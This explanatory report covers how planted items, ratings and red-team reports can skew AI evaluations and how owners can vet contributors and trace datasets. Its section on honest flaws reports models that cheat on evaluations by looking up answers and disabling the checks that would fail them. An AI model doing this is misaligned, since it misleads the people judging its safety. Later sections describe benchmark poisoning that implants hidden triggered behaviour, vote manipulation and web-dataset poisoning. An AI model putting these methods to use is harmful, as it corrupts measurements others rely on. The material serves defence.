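# Detecting planted contributions to AI evaluation data and red-team reports

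## What a planted contribution is and what it can change

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers rely on evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and outsiders rely on them to choose between products or judge a danger. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the common form as a set of tasks that correspond to real-world problems, with automatic grading functions that assess a model's work at scale.

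An evaluation dataset is a set of items. Each item is a question or task with either a scoring rule or a reference answer, against which the evaluator compares the model's answer. Scoring code makes the comparison and adds up the marks. Some qualities, such as the helpfulness of advice, have no single right answer, so evaluators use human ratings, in which a rater grades a reply or votes for the better of two. For a red-team report, a tester tries to make a model misbehave, then writes a report claiming that the model or its safeguards fail in a stated way, with evidence attached.

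Few organisations produce all of this themselves. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks, which are published evaluation datasets with scoring rules, generally come from third parties. Sometimes the supplier has ties to a company whose models are tested. The paper's example is the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, whose maker, Epoch AI, disclosed OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI had announced its own results on the benchmark. Academics and freelance experts write items, contract workers grade answers, and volunteers send items and code to open-source projects. Models now write items and grade answers too. Members of the public vote on Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare the replies of two anonymous models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 3 million votes on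 more than 400 public models. Red-team reports come from employees, hired specialists and strangers who respond to bounty offers.

A contributor is any person, company or model that supplies one of these things. A planted contribution is one that somebody has deliberately made false or slanted to change the evaluation's conclusion. A good deal of bad evaluation data is not planted, because it was not distorted deliberately or was not meant to change the conclusion.

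### What does not count as planted

Flaws in evaluation data can arise from honest error, without anyone planting them. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. Careless filler is deliberate in a sense, but a contractor who pastes in machine-written answers to finish a batch does it for the pay and doesn't care which model wins.

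Honest drift in a labeler's standards can look exactly like sabotage. *The Eval-Set Poison Pill*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, describes an unnamed team whose model passed every internal test while customers grew less satisfied. One labeler, who had since left, had graded 11% of the items and had been too lenient on the fault the team was trying to fix. The essay attributes this to drifting standards, not malice, but the labels alone could not have shown which it was.

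Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score even when every item is correct. Contamination can be accidental or fraudulent. *Questionable practices in ML* classifies training on the test set as plausibly accidental, since test questions circulate on the web, and rephrasing test data to train on it as never accidental. Even fraudulent contamination is not planting, because the developer has tampered with the model's training without changing the test.

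The model under test can also cheat. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines this as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers built it. In CAISI's own logs, they found models looking up answers online and disabling the checks that would have failed them. They estimated that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the method. A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions. The two studies used different measures, so their figures don't show a clear trend. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported cheating probabilities from a new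 benchmark, CheatBench, ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

In all these cases the contributors were honest and the model found a loophole. But scoring code that accepts a worthless answer is a planted contribution if its author left that loophole open on purpose, even though it is a model that exploits it.

Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to enter. The Decoder, in *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, reported that Meta privately tested at least 27 versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4 and later acknowledged entering a chatbot tuned for the benchmark. Arena replied in *Our response* that any provider may test several variants before release. Meta tailored the model it entered but did not forge votes.

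### Poisoning a test and poisoning a model

In most of the security literature, "poisoning" refers to attacks on training. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the term for attacks on training or fine-tuning. In the simplest version, an attacker adds a trigger, such as an unusual word, to some training examples and changes their answers. The finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives the attacker's answer. *AI Integrity* (2026) separates sabotage, which degrades a model's performance, from subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

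A planted test item does not change the model or give it hidden behaviour. It makes the measurement wrong, along with any decision that rests on it. This is easier to repair in one respect, because the owner can delete the suspect items and recalculate the score, whereas a poisoned model may keep its bad behaviour through further training on clean data. Fendley and colleagues call this property persistence. But recalculating the score does not undo a release or purchase that has already happened.

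The separation holds only while test data stays out of the model's development. Wu and colleagues exclude data used only for evaluation because it gives false data no way into training. They study developers who train on a benchmark's data, or on other data expected to improve their score. Across three tasks and two small open models, training on the poisoned data raised the benchmark score in all 30 configurations. It also implanted a hidden behaviour that appeared on 82% to 100% of the inputs meant to trigger it.

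A planted contribution can change how an AI system behaves even without training. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after each round of tests, while the underlying model stays fixed. A poisoned benchmark led later versions of one agent to write code that skipped the check on a website's identity, even on ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark. The fault often survived further rounds on clean tests. On another agent, the attack worked only after the researchers altered one of its internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done. These are laboratory results, and they depend on details of the agents. Still, an owner whose benchmark feeds training or self-improvement has to guard against changes to the system's behavior as well as the other difficulties described here.

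Training sets are much larger than test sets, but their size only partly protects them from planted contributions. Malwarebytes' *You can poison AI with just 250 dodgy documents* (2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 tampered documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Planted test items can affect a score without any learning process, and their effect is easy to calculate. In a test of 200 equally weighted items, each item is worth half a percentage point, whoever wrote it.

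Planted contributions can have a larger effect when rankings are close. Researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 ratings changed the top-ranked model on Arena's data, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. They chose those two ratings after seeing the full data, which an attacker voting in advance cannot do. The result therefore shows how small a lead can be but suggests little about how difficult an attack would be.

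### What contributors may want

The material that a dishonest contributor supplies depends on the result that he or she is after.

| Aim | Contributions that serve it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a product's score | Items that suit the product, reference answers that match its mistakes, generous ratings, votes for it | The product looks more capable than it is |
| Lower a rival's score | Items or reference answers slanted against the rival, harsh ratings, votes against it | The rival drops in the ranking |
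| Hide a hazard | Safety items too easy to fail, lenient ratings of harmful replies, a red-team report that omits a working attack | A dangerous model passes |
| Raise a false alarm | An invented or exaggerated red-team report, harsh ratings of harmless replies | A developer delays or restricts a sound model |
| Collect a bounty | A report of a staged failure, or of an old one presented as new | The payer loses money and staff time |
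| Keep a preferred model in use | Items that the present model passes and a replacement would fail | Every replacement looks like a step backwards |

The last aim, and the least familiar, is described by tianpan.co. A contributor to a shared test set supplies examples that closely fit the current prompt or model, so that any change looks like a regression and the team rolls it back. The contributor can do this by choosing which examples to submit, without falsifying any answers, so the definition of a planted contribution includes slanted as well as false material.

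An evaluation's owner is much better placed to catch a planted false alarm than a hidden hazard. An alarming report gives the developer a reason to try to reproduce the failure, and that attempt may reveal that the report was fabricated. When a planted contribution hides a hazard, there is no reported failure to prompt a check.

The person with the motive may also have no link to any AI company, in which case a check on contributors' employers would miss them. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put the volume of bets on AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025, with bettors watching Arena's leaderboard closely. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* notes that one market on the betting site Polymarket pays out according to which company's model tops Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2026.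 Castle sells bot detection, so it has an interest in the threat, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A bettor needs the false votes to survive only until the market settles, so a correction two days later comes too late.

### Ten items out of two hundred

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, ten from each of 20 contributors. Nineteen contributors are honest, and the other wrote ten items to favour model B over model A.

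| | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 190 honest items | 133 (70.0%) | 129 (67.9%) |
| 10 planted items | 2 | 9 |
| All 200 items | 135 (67.5%) | 138 (69.0%) |

A leads B by 2.1 points on the honest items but trails by 1.5 points on the whole set, so one of the twenty contributors has moved the gap by about 3.6 points and reversed the order. A's honest lead was four items, so B had to win the planted ten by at least five to come out ahead, and it won them by seven. Ten planted items can't overturn a lead of ten or more items (about 5.3 points) on the other 190, so whether one contributor can reverse the order depends on how close the models were to begin with.

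The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. Here it is about 3.3 points for either model, and a different draw of 200 honest items could easily have shifted each score by that much. The scores therefore don't support a confident claim that either model is better, with or without the planted items. The planted items still matter because leaderboards rank the models anyway and people act on the rankings.

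A larger test does not help if the planted share stays the same. With 20,000 items, 5% of them planted in the same pattern, the standard error falls to about a third of a point, but B's false lead remains 1.5 points. The wrong order then looks well established because the error bars account only for random variation in which items were sampled, not for bias from planted items.

Suppose instead that the benchmark measures a dangerous skill, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 68% or more. A scores 70.0% on the honest items, but the same ten planted items lower its score on the full set to 67.5%, so the developer doesn't apply the safeguards.

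### How well documented the problem is

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which a contributor planted false items, reference answers, ratings, scoring code or red-team reports in an AI evaluation to change its result. Some reports come close. The essay on tianpan.co claims that studies in 2025 and 2026 found crafted submissions, of the kind that protects a preferred model, in several public benchmarks, but it names none of the benchmarks. Its one detailed story is about the labeler whose standards drifted. Both the claim and the story are anecdotes, which can show what a failure might look like but not how often it happens. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated Arena's votes and profited from bets on the ranking. The site's operators disputed that the attack got past their defences, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

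Experiments show that an attack is feasible under stated conditions. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that roughly a thousand votes could promote a favoured model or demote a rival, but the result comes from an offline simulation that assumed the site lacked bot protection and other defences.

Deliberate falsification does occur in areas close to AI evaluation, though neither of the two cases here involved an evaluation itself. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it within a day. In June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song after a betting market had already paid out on its chart position. Castle, which recounts the episode, says no public proof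 connects the streams to the bets.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that planting is rare, since it could about as easily mean that hardly anyone has looked. According to tianpan.co, most evaluation sets record each label but not who made it or when, and few organisations assign anyone to audit the test itself. If that is right, a planted item would usually pass for an ordinary mistake.

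The base rate, which is the share of all contributions that are planted before anyone runs a check, is unknown. A check's performance is easier to learn. An owner can estimate its sensitivity (the share of planted contributions it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of honest contributions it flags) by running it on a mixture of deliberate fakes and carefully verified material. The sensitivity estimate will be only as good as the fakes' resemblance to what a real adversary would submit.

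## Vetting the people who contribute

An evaluation's owner can vet contributors before they submit any material. Vetting narrows the group of people who could plant an item and gives the owner a name to trace a bad item back to, though it can't show that a particular item is honest. Most of the public evidence concerns people who write training data or answer paid surveys, but data suppliers often recruit the same people to evaluate models. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the supplier Mercor by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a contractor who first wrote model answers with lists of marking criteria. When that project vanished, Mercor offered her another, grading a chatbot's conversations with real users. To be accepted, she had sat an interview with an AI voice called Melvin, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software.

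Scale AI, another large supplier, appears to have done much less when it staffed "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 that Inc. magazine obtained. Scale was supposed to hire subject experts, but contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning. A former queue manager, who reviewed the work, told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees that clients required. Scale once sent 800 spammers to this manager's team. Many spammers were paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them, and some whom Scale removed came back by disguising their location.

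Scale disputes this account and says it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents describe spam entering the programme but not how much of it reached Google. The spam was filler rather than planted data, but reviewers who let gibberish through would have been unlikely to notice a well-written item with a wrong reference answer.

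### Identity

An identity check usually links an account to a government document, a phone number and a tax record. CloudResearch, which sells access to survey participants, also requires a selfie that matches the document. These checks stop casual duplicate accounts and make it harder for an excluded person to return.

Identity checks reduce honest contributors' privacy. According to DeleteMe, which sells a data-removal service, Scale's Outlier platform collects IDs, selfies and possibly face or voice data, and may keep them for up to two years. Stored documents can leak. Mercor disclosed a hack in March 2026, and Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* (2026) reported five lawsuits in which contractors allege that Mercor may have exposed Social Security numbers and addresses.

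Country bans shut out every honest expert in the banned countries, while dishonest ones can get around them by pretending to be somewhere else. Memos and guidelines from the Bulba programme called for denying or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

Differences in pay between countries have also created a market in verified accounts. Outlier bases its pay on local norms, so a European or American account is worth more than a Kenyan one. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups under false names and found people selling accounts outright, or letting someone else do the work and splitting the wage. One man with a Kenyan phone number asked a reporter to lend his Spanish identity and phone number for a new Outlier account. When the reporters advertised for workers, offering 40% of an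 account's earnings, one applicant replied that his current account owner, in Canada, gave him half. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts.

These investigations show that accounts are traded, but they reveal little about how many of those accounts work. AlgorithmWatch's reporters stopped before uploading an ID, so they never learned whether the borrowed identity would have passed. When they tried to buy an account, the seller took $100, asked for $50 more and handed over nothing. Outlier also catches some traded accounts, and one organiser complained that it had blocked 40 of his. The company told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it looks for suspicious behaviour. It did not directly answer when asked whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are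 the ones who do the work.

A check at sign-up can't establish who will do the work. It shows that a particular person presented a particular document on the day the account opened. The work comes later from whoever has the login, which may be someone who bought the account, a relative or a chatbot. If someone else is doing the work, later checks of degree and employer examine the wrong person, because they rely on the name on the account. To find out who is writing the items, the evaluation's owner has to check again while the work is going on, perhaps with a new selfie at login or a short call about an item just submitted.

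Live calls can fail too. *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije*, an article about Mercor in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, cites former employees who said candidates had used false identities and several people had coordinated during a single video interview. Some contractors were reportedly hired through family members. After Mercor tightened its procedures and brought in specialist verification firms, suspicious applications fell sharply but did not stop.

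An owner who buys contributions through a supplier also depends on the supplier's honesty. Two American market research firms, Op4G and Slice, spent years selling survey answers they knew were false. According to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, conspirators at the firms recruited people they called "ants" to pose as genuine respondents, and coached them on the screening questions and how long to spend on a survey. The firms billed more than $10 million for tainted work, and in later years false data brought in about 90% of their revenue.

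Knowing the sellers personally did not protect clients of the survey firm Op4G from fraud. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) describes David Victorson, a psychologist who had been pleased with the firm's data in 2013 and had shared a meal with its vice president for sales. The firm mixed real answers with false ones, and an FBI agent told Victorson there was no way to know how much of his later data was bad. He collected it all again, and the main findings held. The whistleblower who exposed the scheme was Op4G's own chief operating officer, not a client. Clients would have had a better chance of detecting the fraud with a contractual right to contact a random selection of contributors directly, without the supplier choosing them.

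### Claimed expertise

An owner can confirm a degree or licence with the institution that issued it. This takes a few days and catches invented credentials, which nobody was looking for in the Bulba programme. The check doesn't show whether the person can write a good test question.

Suppliers increasingly leave that judgement to software. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes video interviews in which an AI avatar assesses the technical depth of an applicant's answers and measures speech, including pace and filler words. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of its talent pool, and applicants with doctorates complain online that they can see no pattern in who gets work. A low acceptance rate shows that many people apply, but it doesn't show whether the interview picks the right ones. Scoring speech also seems likely to count against people working in a second language, even if they know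 their subject well.

Of the checks used to vet contributors, an expertise check offers the least protection against someone planting false data. A corrupt specialist passes it more easily than an honest amateur, and can write a false reference answer that only another specialist would question.

### Conflicts of interest

A contributor's declaration of interests should cover anything that could make a particular result profitable: jobs and consulting for AI developers, shares, close relatives' ties, and bets on model rankings. Honest contributors will disclose these connections, and they are probably most of the people who have them. A liar can leave the form blank, but a false signed declaration gives the owner a reason to remove all of that person's work without having to prove that each item is slanted.

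Contributors can't always declare which developers they have worked for, because suppliers keep the names from them. Mercor's managers told the contractor in 凤凰网's feature only that she was working for "the client". This secrecy helps somewhat with grading, since a rater who doesn't know whose model she is marking will find it harder to favour one. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor's clients. An expert could write training material for one developer, then write test items for a benchmark that ranks the same developer, and be unable to tell the benchmark's owner about the conflict. The owner has to ask the supplier for each contributor's client history.

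A strict ban on contributors with ties to developers might protect a benchmark from conflicts of interest but leave it too easy, because developers have hired many of the people best able to write hard questions. A more workable rule would keep consultants away from items and ratings that affect their client's products or its direct rivals, and have someone without the tie review the rest of their work.

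### A trial task and a cap on volume

In a trial task, the candidate produces a real item or set of ratings under the ordinary instructions. A reviewer who knows the subject then compares the work with the trusted sample, the small set that the owner has judged independently. The trial screens out people who can't do the work, including some with genuine degrees. It delays the start, and the owner should pay candidates for it because experts with other offers will skip an unpaid test. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the US, lists unpaid training time among those workers' problems. The trial fails if candidates take more care than they will later, if somebody else takes it for them, or if someone who passed later sells the account.

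A cap on how much each contributor may supply works differently from the other steps, because it limits the damage from someone who has passed them all. Suppose one contributor supplies a share s of the items. Model A leads model B by H points on everyone else's items and by P points on that contributor's, where P is negative if B does better. A's lead on the whole test is then

(1 − s)H + sP.

In the earlier 200-item example, s was 5%, H was 2.1 and P was −70, so A trailed by 1.5 points. With a cap of four items (2%), the worst the dishonest contributor could do is write four that B always passes and A always fails, so that P is −100. If A's lead on the other 196 items is still 2.1 points, A still leads overall, by less than a tenth of a point.

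However, the owner now needs at least 50 contributors instead of 20 and has to vet them all. A narrow specialty may not have 50. Caps also limit what a good worker can earn. Verasight, a survey company that limits how many surveys each person may take, argues that this improves answers by removing the reason to rush, though it makes this argument in advertising its own panel.

A cap on items per account limits each person's share only if identity checks stop people from using several accounts. The organiser who lost 40 Outlier accounts could have supplied 160 of the 200 items without breaking a four-item limit. Open recruitment is even more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, advertised through professional networks and social media, that was expected to draw about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the count jumped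 to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A jump like this is easy to see, and an owner can set the intake to pause automatically when one occurs.

### Checks after admission

People change employers, sell accounts and get tired, so a contributor who was acceptable at first may not remain so. Owners can renew declarations, repeat the identity check and watch for signs that a different person has taken over an account, such as a sudden change in location, working hours or typing rhythm. They can also check whether a rater's accuracy has slipped by using gold questions, which are items with known answers hidden in ordinary work.

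Most of the people monitored this way are honest. Workers on Outlier told reporters about software that tracks activity and captures screenshots, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. A source familiar with the company said the software is meant to get payments right, not to watch people continuously.

Much of the monitoring is meant to catch people who submit a chatbot's work as their own. As when someone rents out an account, the person who was vetted did not do the work. The actual source of the work has not been vetted and may be one of the models under test. Contributors who openly record their use of a model raise separate questions of bias.

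Chatbot use among paid contributors varies widely between platforms. In a series of surveys with 250 responses, Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found signs of chatbot help in under 10% of responses from Prolific, a British recruitment platform, and over 80% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A pilot study reported in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* used a different measure and got a higher figure for Prolific, where 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reported that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts, and that several people who helped to train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for taking them.

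### Automated contributors: what is possible and what is common

An automated agent can complete the work with no person involved. The best-known demonstration is Westwood's 2025 PNAS paper, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, which reports about 43,800 evaluations of a synthetic survey respondent. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully should get right, the respondent passed 99.8%. Passing an attention check is therefore no longer good evidence that a contributor is human. The respondent could also follow an instruction to push a poll's result in a chosen direction, which is the survey equivalent of a planted rating.

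In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that such an agent can fill in a survey once a person has given it the link. They deny that this shows agents could remain undetected on a managed panel, where the platform keeps a history for each account and compares behaviour across many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check the central result. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026. One of the five authors, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it.

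The point about account histories seems right for a newly opened account but is weaker for a bought one, which comes with a history. AlgorithmWatch found Prolific accounts among those advertised for sale.

Gordon was also the lead author of a Prolific-funded study of how often AI agents answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported that the researchers flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk. The study's abstract, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, instead counts 13 samples from 10 platforms. The flagged responses were poor and looked more like the output of older scripts than of chatbots. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents.

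Prolific built the detector and paid for the study. Two of the authors are its employees and a third is a past adviser, while the remaining academics said the firm did not pay them. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, citing Prolific's financial stake and the fact that outsiders can't test the detector. In the authors' trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The result is good, but the 125 surveys came from only five agents, one of them Prolific's own. Zero errors in 124 human surveys is also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%.

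University researchers have since tested survey platforms for AI agents without relying on Prolific's tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but common AI agents often failed. They then counted how many respondents on each platform failed at least one of the five.

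| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's figure does not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person, so the independent study supports the company's claims about its own panel. The study fits less well with the finding of 1% or less everywhere outside Mechanical Turk. Part of the gap may come from human respondents who pasted in answers, which Zhang and colleagues note could also trigger their tests. For an owner recruiting raters, the choice of platform looks more important than any single question added to the task.

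The in-person group also kept the researchers from using bad tests. More than 16% of verified humans failed some of the original 12 tests, so an owner relying on those would have accused many honest people. Keeping the tests secret helped too. Outside experts who didn't know what the tests contained built six agents to get past them, and the tests caught all six. Another agent, whose designer had full access to the tests, evaded every test it tried to. It cost $6.23 to run per survey, while each survey paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people.

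Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to earn money from surveys. This is reassuring about people who want survey payments. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes these people as trying to earn a few dollars, with no wish to do harm. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion is much less reassuring about a planter, who expects to profit from a changed ranking and to whom $6.23 would hardly matter. None of these studies estimates how many contributors want to change an evaluation's result.

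### How pay and checking shape behaviour

Payment per item rewards speed, and a deadline strengthens the effect. A contractor told bianet that her client had slashed the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when a task ran over. Under that rule, working carefully can cost someone money they would have earned by using a chatbot. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it rewards slowness and gives the supplier a reason to install monitoring software. A bounty that pays only for a demonstrated failure gives a tester nothing for a thorough search that finds none, so it encourages exaggerated or recycled claims. The maintainers of the software tool curl have had this problem with machine-written bug reports.

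Few owners can afford to have a second expert review everything, so they check a sample. Let q be the chance that a reviewer checks an item, r the chance that the reviewer recognises a shortcut, L what the worker loses if caught, and c what the shortcut saves. Honest work is then the better bet when

q × r × L > c.

Suppose a task pays $40 and a chatbot saves the worker time worth $20. If the owner checks one item in ten and reviewers recognise half the shortcuts, the chance of getting caught is 5%, so L, the loss from being caught, has to exceed $400 to deter the shortcut. Withholding payment accounts for only $40 of that, and the rest has to come from future work that the contributor would be sorry to lose. Future work is often uncertain. The contractor in 凤凰网's feature saw her first project stop two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it within days. A supplier that offers steadier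 work gives contributors more reason to work honestly, and may get better data for the same checking budget.

The threat of lost wages doesn't deter a planter, because somebody else is paying for the result. Sampling can then only detect planted items, and it will often miss them. If a contributor plants ten items, checking one in ten gives a 65% chance of reviewing at least one of them. If reviewers recognise only half of the planted items they read, the chance of catching any falls to 40%. Many quality systems check newcomers heavily and trusted contributors lightly, so a planter can submit honest work for a few weeks and then face fewer checks. The owner can keep a minimum rate of checking for everyone, at times that contributors can't predict, and spend part of the checking budget on the items that most affect the gap between models.

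## Checking the origin of outside datasets

Many evaluations also use datasets that the owner downloaded, bought or scraped from the web. The owner usually can't vet the people who wrote the items, and others may have edited the file since its release. The owner can still trace the file's history and record everything that happens to it from then on, but each step gives only limited information.

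| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find the original publisher | Who released the dataset | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Compare the copy with the original | Which items somebody added, removed or changed | Whether the original items were correct |
| Record a cryptographic hash | Whether the file has changed since then | Anything that happened earlier |
| Freeze the version | Which items produced a given score | Whether those items were sound |
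| Log every later edit | Who changed what, when and why | Whether the change was right |

### From the copy back to the publisher

The search for a dataset should start from the paper or web page that announced it. Anyone can upload a copy to a hosting site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle under a similar name, so searching there may turn up the wrong one.

A dataset can also have several legitimate versions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrects a test of whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. It starts from a 2022 revision of a 2017 dataset, changes 211 labels and removes 56 unanswerable items. The best models score about 95% on the corrected test, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable. With scores that close, an owner who used the older labels by mistake could get a different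 ranking without anyone having acted in bad faith.

Once the owner has both the copy and the original, a short program can match the items and list the differences. Somebody then has to read only those differences. It's better to compare items than raw files, because a harmless change of format can alter every line.

These checks don't help if the publisher is the attacker. In Wu and colleagues' study, the adversary can be the benchmark's creator, and every downloaded copy would then match the original. An owner therefore has reason to ask about a publisher's funding and commercial ties, just as they would with an individual contributor.

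*AI Data Security* (2025), the main official guidance in this area, suggests that buyers of data require a formal certificate from the supplier stating that the data is free from known compromised material. The guidance comes from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. A supplier who has never looked for compromised material could sign the certificate truthfully, so its value is mostly contractual.

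Scraped data has no publisher to ask about its origin. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes an attack harder, but it doesn't filter out common mistakes, which also appear on many websites.

### Hashes, versions and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. An owner who records the hash today can therefore check in two years whether the file has changed.

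*Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for checking the files of locally run language models, points out that a hash check is only as reliable as the source of the expected hash. If the hash is on the same web page as the download, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. It's safer to get the hash from a separate place, such as the published paper, or to use a digital signature, which the publisher makes with a secret key and anyone can verify with the matching public key.

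A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, but not that its contents were correct to begin with. If a contributor planted a false reference answer before the publisher computed the hash, every faithful copy contains the false answer and passes the check. The NSA similarly warns that content credentials, the signed records of a media file's origin and edits, provide context but can't show whether the content is true.

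The owner freezes a version by keeping a read-only copy under a version number, and reports that number with every score. Corrections go into a new version. Otherwise, two models tested a month apart may be scored on different data.

The log of later edits should record the old and new content, the editor, the date, the reason and the evidence. NSA recommends an append-only database, in which people can add entries but can't overwrite them, and whoever makes a change signs it. The developer verifies the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data. An evaluation's owner can do the same before every test run. If a contributor later comes under suspicion, the owner can use the log to trace what else they changed.

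Philippov and colleagues show how thorough a record of corrections can be. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, and two matching votes decided the label under a rule fixed in advance. The team released every reviewer's choice and reasoning, so outsiders can examine the basis for each of the 211 changes. Anyone trying to pass off a false correction would have needed two of the lexicographers to agree. But the lexicographers saw only the flagged items, so a wrong label that matched the models' answers would probably have stayed in the dataset.

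Standard software inventories don't capture all of this. *TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes its own inventory format for AI systems, reviews two existing ones. SPDX can store a file's checksum but has no structured way to record a dataset's versions. CycloneDX can list revisions as separate components but has no systematic way to show how one revision led to the next or which model used which revision. For a small test set, a version-control system such as Git is enough. But an administrator can rewrite Git's history, so someone else should keep a copy of the latest hash.

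### Web datasets that changed after indexing

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the content itself, and each user downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images, with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this lets a stranger change the data after the publisher has indexed it. When a website's domain name expires, whoever buys it controls the images that people download from it.

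"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

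*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reported the 250-document experiment, indicated that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, so even a share of 0.01% may be harmful.

Carlini and colleagues described a related attack on Wikipedia, which releases snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edits a page just before its snapshot gets the false text into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer reverts the edit minutes later. The researchers estimated that such edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles without other safeguards, but Wikipedia also limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive addresses. They proposed holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators' corrections came in. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share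 of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

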